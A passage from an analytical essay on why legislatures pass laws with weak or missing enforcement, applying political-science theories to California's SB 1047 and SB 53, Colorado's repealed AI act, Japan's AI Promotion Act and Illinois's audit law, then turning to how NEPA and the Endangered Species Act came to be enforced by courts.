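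Legislators also want to avoid blame. *Legislative choice of regulatory forms* (Fiorina, 1982) asks why Congress sometimes sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. One answer is that regulation always hurts somebody, and legislators who pass a general instruction and let an agency work out the details can take credit for acting and blame the agency for the costs. Fiorina's earlier book, *Congress: Keystone of the Washington Establishment* (1977), argues that they can gain again by helping constituents who complain about the agency.

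Fiorina presented such answers as possibilities, most of them compatible with one another, and left the question open. It is also unclear why voters wouldn't blame legislators for handing over the decision. The theory's main limit here, though, is that it requires an agency to take the blame. It reasonably explains a statute that has an enforcer but no clear standard, but it is a poor explanation for California's AB 2013 because that law names no enforcer.

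### What opponents can get

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example by having the state keep out new competitors. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few companies can often defeat a much larger public. Each company has a lot at stake, while each citizen has very little and will benefit from other people's efforts even without contributing.

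Suppose a rule would cost five companies $20 million each and spare 50 million people a harm worth $4 each. Its benefits of $200 million are twice its costs. If a $1 million lobbying campaign would cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the campaign is worth $2 million to each company, so a single company could sensibly pay for all of it. If a citizen's letter would raise the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point, writing it is worth four thousandths of a cent to the citizen.

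Companies in this position may still accept a law if it costs them little or hurts smaller rivals more. The bill then keeps its title and general duties but loses its expensive clauses, and its exemptions fit particular companies. McCubbins (1983) built a similar formal model, in which an industry's structure and interest groups' preferences largely determine the form regulation takes. On that view, a bill that affects five frontier developers should have different enforcement machinery from one that affects thousands of employers, even if the same legislators wrote both.

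Concentrated interests don't always win. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed strict environmental and safety laws that imposed heavy costs on well-organised industries. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", in which an advocate uses a scandal or disaster to mobilise a usually inattentive public. The industry still has its lobbyists after public attention fades, so such a law is most likely to be strong when it passes and to weaken later through delays, amendments and small budgets.

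Opponents who can't stop a law can still make it work badly. Terry Moe, in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), argued that the American system gives opponents many chances to block a bill, so supporters have to offer them something. Opponents often want an agency with divided authority, slow procedures and plenty of openings for appeal. In 1970, unions wanted the Labor Department to control all of workplace safety regulation. After business groups resisted, Congress let the department write rules and inspect workplaces, but gave research to a different agency and appeals to a separate commission.

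Moe also thought that supporters cause some of the damage. They expect their opponents to control the agency one day, so they restrict it with detailed rules and deadlines, which also slow it down under friendly leaders. A cumbersome procedure is therefore weak evidence of sabotage until the reader knows who proposed it.

Sean Farhang's *The Litigation State* (2010) explains when legislators prefer private lawsuits to agency enforcement. If they distrust the president, they expect an agency run by presidential appointees to enforce the law weakly. Letting victims sue avoids that problem and needs little public money. Legislators can encourage suits by making losing defendants pay the winner's legal fees or by multiplying damages. Farhang found that Congress used these incentives more often when the president came from the opposing party.

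A dispute over who would control enforcement also shaped the first major US regulatory agency. Law & Liberty's *Competition Between Courts and Agencies* recounts that in 1887 the Senate supported a railway commission whose members it would confirm. The opposing coalition wanted the courts to enforce the law because it feared that the Senate, and through it the railroads, would have too much control over a commission.

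Legislators who design enforcement machinery to be weak can misjudge how it will work. When Congress drafted the 1964 Civil Rights Act, civil rights groups wanted an agency that could order employers to stop discriminating. Republicans whose votes the bill needed would not accept one. The compromise created a commission that could investigate and mediate but not issue orders, and let workers sue and recover legal fees. Workers and their lawyers brought so many cases that private suits became a powerful way to enforce the act.

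Farhang studied Congress, and the theory needs adjusting for the states. Most states elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so legislators who distrust the governor's agencies may still be content to leave enforcement to the attorney general. A state law may therefore not allow private suits because the legislature trusts its attorney general. But business groups also lobby hard against private suits, and the law would read the same if they had succeeded.

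### When passing the law counts as the result

The theories so far mostly assume that voters can remove legislators. In *Symbolic Legitimacy and Chinese Environmental Reform* (2018), the UCLA law professor Alex Wang asks what symbolic reform does for a government that doesn't depend on competitive elections. He starts from the common view that China's leaders justify their rule mainly by performance, especially economic growth and social stability, which makes them vulnerable if performance falters. Reform gives them some protection, because a busy programme of laws, plans and campaigns suggests competence and commitment regardless of what it achieves.

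This works because citizens often can't judge results, whether because the subject is complicated, the data is poor, or the state controls the information. They then judge the government by its actions, such as passing a law or reorganising a ministry. Nationalist politics can make them less inclined to check, since critics seem disloyal. Wang calls this "performing performance".

Wang expects reform to be more than symbolic where people can see the problem for themselves. Everyone in a Chinese city can see smog, so leaders have a strong reason to reduce air pollution. Soil pollution and ozone-depleting chemicals are much harder for citizens to monitor, which leaves more room for purely symbolic reform. Climate policy falls somewhere in between.

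Wang thinks some Chinese reform has worked and doesn't call it a sham. The article doesn't empirically study how citizens respond, so its central psychological claim remains a hypothesis, but it does rely on some evidence about what Chinese citizens expect. In surveys by Ethan Michelson, Chinese people who lost a legal case were dissatisfied even if they thought the procedure was fair, whereas Americans in comparable research were satisfied with a fair procedure even when they lost.

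This account also makes the presence of enforcement machinery less informative. According to Wang, enforcement campaigns, and even actual results, can have symbolic value. A government that wants to look effective may therefore give a law an enforcer and publicise a few cases. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check the results and whether the state ever publishes bad ones.

### Explanations in good faith

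Legislators often lack the expertise to write detailed rules in a technical field, and some Dutch theorists think they shouldn't try. *How Law Matters* describes their proposal, in which the legislature writes general clauses, and officials, experts and the people affected work out the meaning together. Heavy fines would be unfair at the start, before anyone has defined the duties, and US courts can strike down penal laws that are too vague.

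Barry and Blühdorn note that symbolic action can maintain political momentum until more information or resources arrive, so even a measure that achieves little may be useful while legislators learn. If legislators passed a statute for this reason, it should contain some plan for learning, such as a review date, a duty to collect data or a power to add rules. Legislators who included none of these may still have been uncertain, but they made little provision for learning more.

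A shortage of money can also lead a legislature to leave out enforcement machinery. Before a vote, legislatures usually get a fiscal note, an official estimate of what a bill would cost the government. In California, the Assembly's appropriations committee sets aside most bills with annual costs above $150,000, then decides on them together in a single hearing and blocks many of them. A sponsor who removes the enforcement office may save the bill, which is hard to criticise if the alternative was no law at all.

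But some enforcement costs the state very little. Legislators can let victims sue, or they can charge the regulated companies fees, as New York and Illinois do in their frontier AI laws. A sponsor who lacked only money should have been interested in these options. If a bill has no public enforcer, no fees and no private suits, the budget probably wasn't the only reason the legislature left enforcement out.

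A legislature may also lack the legal power to do more. Congress can't order state officials to run a federal regulatory programme, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Printz v. United States* (1997). Courts may also treat a rule requiring companies to publish information as compelled speech under the First Amendment, so cautious drafters may make the duty vague or the penalty small. If legal limits were the cause, there should be written advice about them, and the legislature's other laws on similar subjects should be weak in similar places.

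Staging means deliberately imposing a duty first and penalties later, as the EU did with training-data summaries. The delay gives companies time to comply and officials time to write guidance and hire staff. Legislators who really intend to stage a law usually write the later date into the original text. Once that date arrives, the government should have staff in place and a few cases in progress.

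Sometimes legislators leave out enforcement because an older law already provides it. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, and courts let plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute. A California legislator could therefore reasonably think that a new duty needs no penalty of its own. The same omission would be harder to justify in a state without such a law.

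The date of a statute matters too. In the 1960s, US federal courts readily let victims sue under statutes that didn't mention private suits. The Supreme Court later became much stricter, and since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) it has required evidence that Congress intended to let victims sue. Members of Congress can no longer leave private suits out of a bill and expect judges to allow them anyway, as they could in 1965.

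### Using the record

A statute's final text can mislead even a careful reader about motives. In the mid-2000s, the British government proposed a law against stirring up religious hatred. Prospect's *Symbolic laws* argued that the bill was a signal to Muslim groups, who had lobbied hard for it, and that the government expected to use it rarely, if ever. The act passed in 2006 seems to confirm this, because prosecutors must show that the words were threatening and that the speaker intended to stir up hatred, and must get the Attorney General's consent.

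According to the parliamentary record, the House of Lords, where many members were worried about free speech, insisted on requiring threatening words and intent. Ministers tried to reverse the changes in the House of Commons and lost, in one case by a single vote. *Prospect* may still have been right about what ministers expected, and the requirement for the Attorney General's consent did come from the ministers' own bill. But anyone who relied only on the act would blame ministers for limits they had voted against.

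Successive drafts are usually the best evidence, because they show what a bill once contained and when it changed. Committee reports may name the groups for and against it. Lobbying disclosures typically give the bill and the amount spent, but not the clause the lobbyist wanted changed. Fiscal notes give the official estimate of what enforcement would cost. None of these will record a deal the parties made before anyone introduced the bill.

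A legislature may leave out enforcement machinery without intending the law to be ineffective. *How Are Symbolic Statutes Created*, Bielska-Brodziak and Suska's study of two cases from Poland, includes legislatures that merely accept a provision's ineffectiveness as well as those that intend it. Legislators may also vote the same way for different reasons, so several explanations can be true of one law.

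A piece of evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a reader thinks industry pressure is half as likely as honest uncertainty to explain a missing fine, so the odds are 1 to 2. The reader then finds that a late amendment deleted the fine but left a clear duty in place. If that happens in 60% of cases involving pressure and 10% of those involving uncertainty, the evidence multiplies the odds by six, making pressure three times as likely as uncertainty. These percentages are guesses, but it helps to state them. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

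| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise between words and enforcement (Aubert) | Opponents drop their objections once enforcement weakens; members call the bill both historic and routine | No draft had stronger enforcement; opponents still vote no |
| Reassurance (Edelman) | Public attention falls after passage; regulated companies then win favourable decisions | Advocates keep watching and complaining; companies fight the law throughout |
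| Position-taking (Mayhew) | Many co-sponsors and press statements, then no hearings or budget requests | Sponsors work for years on funding and repairs |
| Shifting blame (Fiorina) | An agency with wide powers and few standards; members later attack its rules | No agency; the statute itself decides who pays |
| Design by opponents (Moe) | Opponents' amendments divide authority or add procedures | The same procedures appear in the supporters' first draft |
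| Concentrated costs (Stigler, Olson) | Lobbying rises before a costly clause disappears; exemptions match particular companies | Affected companies hardly lobby; the costliest clauses survive |
| Trust in the public enforcer, so no private suits (Farhang) | Allies of the majority control enforcement; no draft includes private suits | An early draft includes private suits, and they disappear after business groups object |
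| Legitimacy (Wang) | Heavy publicity; weakest machinery where citizens can't see results | The state publishes results that outsiders can check, including failures |
| Real uncertainty | A review date, data collection or a power to add rules | A clear duty without a penalty; sponsors ignore workable standards from witnesses |
| No budget | A fiscal note prices enforcement, and the clause goes soon afterwards | Cheap options, such as fees on companies or private suits, are missing too |
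| Limits on state power | Written legal advice; the same gap in similar laws | The same legislature punishes similar conduct elsewhere |
| Deliberate staging | The first draft has a date for penalties; officials hire staff and issue guidance | Legislators move the date just before it arrives; nobody has prepared |
| Trust in older general law | Bill reports name the older law, and the text leaves it available | A clause rules out other remedies; officials say that the older law doesn't apply |

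Some pairs of explanations are almost impossible to separate before a law takes effect. Edelman's reassurance and Mayhew's position-taking both lead to a strict duty, little enforcement and a large majority. They differ mainly over whether the public stops paying attention and whether companies then gain, and no one can know either on the day of the vote.

Legislators who don't know what to require and legislators who know but want someone else to take the blame can pass the same law, one that sets a vague duty and gives an agency power to make rules. Their reaction to the agency's first unpopular rule would help show which motive they had, but that rule may come years later.

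Lack of money and industry pressure are especially hard to tell apart when the budget process is closed. An appropriations committee can remove an enforcement clause without explaining why, and the fiscal note will make cost look like the reason even if the real reason was lobbying. If no one proposed a cheaper way to enforce the law, that suggests industry pressure, but only weakly, since a sponsor in a hurry may not have thought of one.

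Legislators may choose a date one year away to give officials time to prepare, or because companies asked for it in the hope of a further delay. The date alone doesn't show which reason applied, and both may have. In that case the motives matter less than what happens during the year, such as whether the agency hires anyone and whether a bill appears to move the date again.

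## How four AI laws came by their enforcement provisions

California legislators wrote two frontier AI bills in two years and gave up some provisions in the second. Colorado legislators replaced their AI law before it took effect. Japan's government never proposed penalties. Illinois adopted the outside audits that California had dropped ten months earlier.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview, Wiener traced the bill to dinners with AI researchers who worried that safety depended on companies' non-binding pledges. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and take precautions against one. Wiener recalled that it drew little attention for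 about three months, until opponents on Twitter noticed it.

SB 1047 lost some of its enforcement provisions before it reached the governor. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it couldn't support the bill as written. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It also opposed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body that would have issued guidance on precautions. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety methods worked best, so officials might prescribe the wrong ones.

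The letter proposed that each developer write and publish its own safety plan, and that the state check little beyond whether the plan existed and whether the developer was honest about it. In exchange, if a catastrophe followed, a court could hold a poor plan against the developer when deciding liability.

Wiener adopted much of this three weeks later. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, reported in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges. Anthropic had requested the limit on lawsuits before harm, according to Brookings, which judged that the change greatly weakened the bill.

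Wiener kept the requirement for outside audits, and a state agency would now write binding rules for auditors. The attorney general could also demand unredacted safety documents. In a second letter that August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill could meaningfully help prevent serious risks, but complained that some pre-harm enforcement remained in the auditing provisions and the agency's role.

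Most of the industry remained opposed. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign, and the San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against the bill. Wiener says polls showed nearly 80% of Californians in favour. Kevin Frazier, one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that such polls mean much, since most people have no settled view on a question like this. But Olson's theory predicts that even a real majority of that size could lose to a smaller group with more at stake.

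Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that its rules applied whether or not anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical study of where AI was heading, and appointed a group of experts to write one.

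In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's size threshold but not to fines, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Wiener's next bill nevertheless kept the threshold for computing power, added one for company revenue that rose to $500 million, and set a much lower maximum fine.

Three trade associations objected to the first of these changes. They quoted the experts' warning that small companies can build risky models, and asked for a law based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Newsom signed the bill anyway. By then the experts had produced the study his veto message asked for, and the new law does require a state department to recommend updates to the thresholds every year. But the reasons he gave for the veto are a poor guide to what had to change before he would sign.

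### What SB 53 lost

Wiener started again in early 2025 with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0. After the experts reported in June, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, one of his messages announcing the change ended with "No liability."

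The bill then briefly became stronger. In July, members added yearly outside audits and fuller enforcement provisions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

From there the bill went to the appropriations committee. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry in late August. The committee released a weaker bill on 29 August, and by 5 September further amendments had removed the audits and most of the other provisions that companies disliked.

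| Provision | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 after July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release of unreasonably risky models | None | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Power to adjust the rules | State agency and expert board | Attorney general | None; a department advises the legislature |
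| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Right to unredacted documents | Attorney general, on request | None | None |

Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, ten times the cap in SB 53. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it could have reached $100 million.

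It is harder to establish who asked for each cut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists them as changes made "to address opposition concerns" but does not match any change to a company. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said at the hearing on 11 September that the floor amendments followed intensive work with interested groups, "including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also credited negotiations with the governor's staff. The governor's office, which had vetoed the first bill, therefore helped to shape the second before legislators voted on it.

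Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator had also talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. When the reporter asked who had made particular edits, the senator's staff said they couldn't answer. Wiener couldn't recall many of the details six days after the hearing. A request for legislative records produced only letters to committees, because the Senate Rules Committee used an exemption to withhold any communications with Wiener's office.

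The whistleblower clause has a better-documented history. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaks of trade secrets and bad publicity. The final text left out contractors and most employees, which is its main limitation. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper overstated its case when it concluded that the law mostly protects people who report harm that has already happened.

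In its letter of July 2024, Anthropic asked for company-written plans, redacted publication, 15 days to report an incident, no new regulator, and whistleblower protections that leave out contractors. SB 53 has all of these. But the letter also accepted that a developer with a poor plan might be liable after a catastrophe, and SB 53 has no such clause, so the companies got lighter enforcement before harm without the liability that was supposed to balance it.

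That doesn't prove that Anthropic requested the result in 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that the experts' report, which SB 53 drew on, also said little about liability. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53 and told legislators that it would legally require practices that many leading developers already followed. It argued that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

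Opponents didn't get everything they wanted. The three trade associations complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for a 60-day cure period, which the final law doesn't include. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law accepts federal standards only for incident reporting.

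Senator Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law and "didn't fly", whereas SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A developer with no safety policy can comply with SB 53 by admitting that it has none, but Wiener expects embarrassment to deter companies from doing so. Wiener thinks private rights of action would make enforcement easier but are very hard to get through a legislature. Even choosing an agency to receive the reports caused a fight, partly because agencies that seemed suitable didn't want the job.

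The record best supports two of the explanations in the previous section, concentrated costs and design by opponents. The companies that faced the costs lobbied, and the provisions that would have cost them most disappeared. By September 2025 the committee listed only nine organisations as opponents, four of which wanted amendments rather than defeat. The comparison with 165 is rough, since the committee warned that some groups hadn't had time to update their positions. But trade association representatives spoke for only a few seconds each at the hearing, and several thanked Wiener for the changes. That also fits Aubert's idea of a compromise.

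Lack of money explains little about these enforcement provisions, because developers would have paid for their own audits and a higher maximum fine costs the state nothing. Lack of money might explain why the attorney general lost the power to write rules, since rulemaking needs staff.

Honest uncertainty about how to regulate AI explains somewhat more. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, called the law "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later rules. That account fits the yearly reports to the legislature but not the deletion of the audits, because audits would have produced some of the best evidence and the experts had stressed independent evaluation.

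Position-taking is a poor explanation for Wiener's part in SB 53. The senator spent two years on the subject, first with a much stronger bill, and lost supporters over it. But in November 2025, shortly after announcing a run for Congress, Wiener said there were no plans to update SB 53, which is some evidence for position-taking.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024, but in an accompanying letter he listed reservations and urged legislators to revise the act before it took effect. The act required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

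Businesses objected to the cost, and some Democrats shared their doubts. In spring 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, introduced a bill to amend it, but he abandoned the bill when the two sides couldn't agree. That May, Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official with power to enforce the act, joined several other Democratic officials in asking legislators to postpone it until January 2027.

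In a special session in August 2025, legislators again failed to agree on a rewrite, so they changed only the start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) incorrectly places the delay before the session.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws used Colorado's act as its example of a bad one. On 9 April 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok chatbot, sued the state in federal court. The Justice Department intervened in the case, and LawFuel lists a federal court injunction among the events before the repeal. On 14 May, SB 26-189 replaced the act and set a new start date of 1 January 2027.

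Colorado's legislative calendar can explain why the state abandoned the act when it did, even without the lawsuit. The regular session ends in May and the act was due to start on 30 June, so legislators had to replace it before the session ended, hold another special session or let it take effect. The governor's objections were also two years old, and both earlier attempts at a rewrite came before the executive order. Federal pressure probably weakened the position of those who wanted to keep the 2024 act, because they now had to defend it in court as well as in the legislature, but it can't explain why the act was already in trouble in 2025.

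The new law removed the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Companies must instead give people notices and explanations, and sometimes a human review. The enforcer and the source of the penalties stayed the same. But the 2024 act let the attorney general demand a company's impact assessments, which would have shown what the company knew about a system's effects. Under the new law, the only records companies must keep are those showing that they met the narrower duties.

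In one respect the loss is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 act might have protected careless companies with good lawyers. A company that completed the act's paperwork would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. People harmed by a biased AI system can still sue under Colorado's older laws against discrimination in employment and housing, which apply to decisions made with AI, but they will have less documentary evidence.

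The replacement is stronger on paper in one other respect. The 2024 act said the attorney general "may" write rules, and the new one requires the attorney general to do so by 1 January 2027. Companies' duties begin the same day, so the statute guarantees them no time between final rules and compliance. Companies unhappy with the rules could ask for another delay when the legislature meets in January.

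Concentrated costs and design by opponents also help explain Colorado's law, but the timing differed from California's. Opponents of California's SB 53 weakened the bill before it passed. Opponents of Colorado's law failed to do that in 2024, and instead used the time between its signing and its start date to weaken it. Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics predicts this kind of retreat after passage.

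Uncertainty also played a part. Polis had asked for revisions from the first day, and few people knew how a small employer could assess the bias of a hiring tool it had bought from someone else. But legislators removed the assessment requirement for everyone. If uncertainty had been their only reason, they might have kept it for large companies and learned from those assessments.

### Japan's open choice

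Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The government's bill had never contained penalties. In February, a government study group had recommended that officials rely on existing laws and companies' voluntary efforts, and add legal restrictions only where voluntary efforts couldn't be expected to work. The main reasons the Cabinet Office gave for the act were that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about the technology.

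These reasons conflict. Anxious citizens might well prefer strict rules, which could slow adoption further. The government argued that criminal law and industry-specific laws already dealt with the worst conduct, so the new act could concentrate on promoting AI. The act set up a national AI headquarters led by the prime minister and let officials issue guidance.

Critics thought this left a gap. The Japanese Communist Party opposed the bill, arguing that it put industry ahead of people's rights. Others asked what the government could do about a company that ignored its guidance. It can do very little unless another law applies. Sexual deepfakes were a particular worry because existing offences didn't clearly cover every case.

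Two good-faith explanations fit the record: trust in older law and uncertainty about what to require. The act includes a general commitment to review how it is working but sets no date, so a government that didn't want to add penalties could postpone the question for years. There is little sign that companies defeated a stronger proposal, because the government never made one. Industry may still have influenced the study group's advice, and comparing successive drafts wouldn't reveal that.

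The act's stated aim is to promote AI, and it is reasonably equipped to do that, so it isn't symbolic legislation under Newig's definition. It would come closer if ministers began presenting it to anxious citizens as protection against harmful AI.

### Illinois and the audits

Illinois legislators passed what California legislators had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the AI Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored the bill, which had bipartisan support. Pritzker justified state action by citing the federal government's reluctance to regulate.

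Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, which is striking given their earlier positions. Anthropic had complained about the audit provisions in SB 1047 two years before, and in 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom for a way to comply with California's rules by following other governments' standards. NewsTalk 600 KCOL mentions some industry opposition but doesn't name the opponents.

The Illinois audit is much narrower than the one in SB 1047, which may explain part of Anthropic's change. SB 1047 would have had auditors check compliance with a law that required reasonable care, under standards set by the state. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own published framework, and the company chooses the auditor. This is close to the audit requirement that California's committee added to SB 53 in July 2025, except that the Illinois audits start two years earlier, in 2028.

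The act's clause on equivalent federal standards, which covers more than incident reporting, is close to what OpenAI had wanted from California. The clause could have made the audits easier for OpenAI to accept, since a federal law might replace several sets of state rules. The timing and the text fit that explanation, but nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI made its support conditional on the clause.

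Cost probably mattered too. By July 2026 the largest developers already had to publish frameworks in California, and New York had passed a similar requirement. Auditing a document that a company already has to write adds much less work than a new regulatory system would. Anthropic's argument about competition also applies, because a developer that already pays for outside checks loses little if its rivals must pay for them too.

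The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small rivals are exempt. The law therefore doesn't fit well with a less generous explanation based on Stigler's theory, that leading companies support regulation because it burdens smaller competitors. That explanation would be stronger if Illinois later lowered the threshold with the large companies' support.

The simplest explanation is that the clause survived because the companies with the most at stake could tolerate it. That is consistent with the Californian record, but it makes their support hard to interpret. They may have come to accept outside scrutiny, or the audit may have been too weak to worry them. If a bill to postpone the audits appears before they begin in January 2028, as happened with Colorado's act, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to defend a requirement that is about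 to cost them money. Their decision would be a useful test of which interpretation is right.

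## Judging whether an unenforced law will later be enforced

Some statutes passed with weak or missing enforcement machinery later became expensive to break. The change came through court rulings, an amendment, a series of private lawsuits, or an official who decided to use a law that predecessors had ignored. It usually took several years, and for one Texas law it took almost thirteen.

### Courts

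President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. Section 101 declares a national policy of protecting the environment. Section 102 requires federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" of the likely effects before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The act does not name an enforcer, set a penalty or mention lawsuits.

The Senate approved the National Environmental Policy Act by voice vote after one day of hearings, and the House approved it by 372 votes to 15, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA — Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972). Much of the act copied the Employment Act of 1946, which made the federal government responsible for keeping the economy prosperous and set up a council to advise the president. Some supporters worried that a declaration alone would be empty. They pointed to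 the oil blowout off Santa Barbara in early 1969, which happened after federal officials had given assurances about precautions. They asked for something that would force agencies to act, and Congress responded with Section 102.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, took eleven months to write its rules under the act. Under those rules, its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless someone at the hearing raised them. In hearings announced before March 1971, the only environmental questions anyone could raise were about radiation. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay, challenged the rules in a federal appeals court.

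In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit distinguished between two sections of the National Environmental Policy Act. Judge Skelly Wright found that section 101 left agencies a lot of discretion, but that section 102 created strict duties that courts could enforce, writing that "Congress did not intend the Act to be such a paper tiger." The Commission had argued that the environmental statement only needed to "accompany" a proposal through review. Wright answered that this would reduce the duty to passing unopened folders between officials, and the court sent the Commission's rules back.

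The National Environmental Policy Act has no provision for lawsuits, but this mattered little because other federal statutes, chiefly the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, already let people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to review it. By mid-1972 there had been more than 200 suits, and agencies had filed draft or final environmental impact statements on 2,933 actions. The Council on Environmental Quality, which had fewer than 60 staff and no power to veto a project, called citizens' lawsuits one of the main forces behind the act's effect. Deutsch, in *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years*, counted almost 500 federal cases. The council's *NEPA Litigation Surveys* still recorded 136 new cases in 2001, along with 30 injunctions or orders sending a decision back to an agency.

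Compliance was uneven, though. Transport projects and the Army Corps of Engineers accounted for about three-quarters of the early filings. The rest of the government produced roughly 300 statements a year for thousands of projects, and the Council suspected that some agencies weren't implementing the act at all.

Courts have also enforced only the procedure. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that once an agency has considered the environmental effects, judges can't overturn its decision just because they would have weighed those effects differently. In 2025 the Court told judges to defer more to agencies on the statements themselves. An agency can therefore write a thorough statement and still build a road where it originally planned. Some plans did change, though. In Georgia, officials moved the route of Interstate 75 after a statement showed the harm it would do around Allatoona Lake.

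*TVA v. Hill* (1978) differs because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 had penalties and let citizens sue. The surprise was the reach of Section 7, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a listed species. Few members of Congress seem to have thought it could stop a large public project, and the House approved the final bill by 355 votes to 4.

A few months before that vote, the biologist David Etnier had found a small fish, the snail darter, in a stretch of river that the Tennessee Valley Authority planned to flood behind its Tellico Dam. Hiram Hill, a law student, and Zygmunt Plater, a law professor, petitioned to have the fish listed, and sued in 1976. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled for them 6 to 3, although the dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $100 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

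Within five months, Congress had changed its mind about the cost and created a committee that could grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt Tellico, members of Congress attached an exemption to a spending bill, and the Authority closed the dam's gates in November 1979. The strict duty still applied to most other projects.

Both laws bind federal agencies, so courts could readily hear these cases. No general federal statute lets people sue a private company for ignoring a federal duty, and courts have rarely inferred a right to sue since *Alexander v. Sandoval*. States have their own rules, but a good starting point is that courts are more likely to enforce an AI law that binds public bodies than one that binds developers.

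### Amendment: toxic air pollutants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 produced very little, even though it had an enforcer, deadlines, and a right for citizens to sue over missed ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to decide which air pollutants were hazardous and list them. Once it listed a pollutant, EPA had 180 days to propose emission standards and another 180 to make them final, and existing plants normally had 90 days to comply. The standards had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and the text didn't expressly allow EPA to consider cost.

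EPA assumed that no dose of a cancer-causing substance is completely safe. Some environmental groups concluded that the only lawful standard for these substances was zero. A zero standard would have put many major industries out of business, according to Garrett and Winner's *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992).

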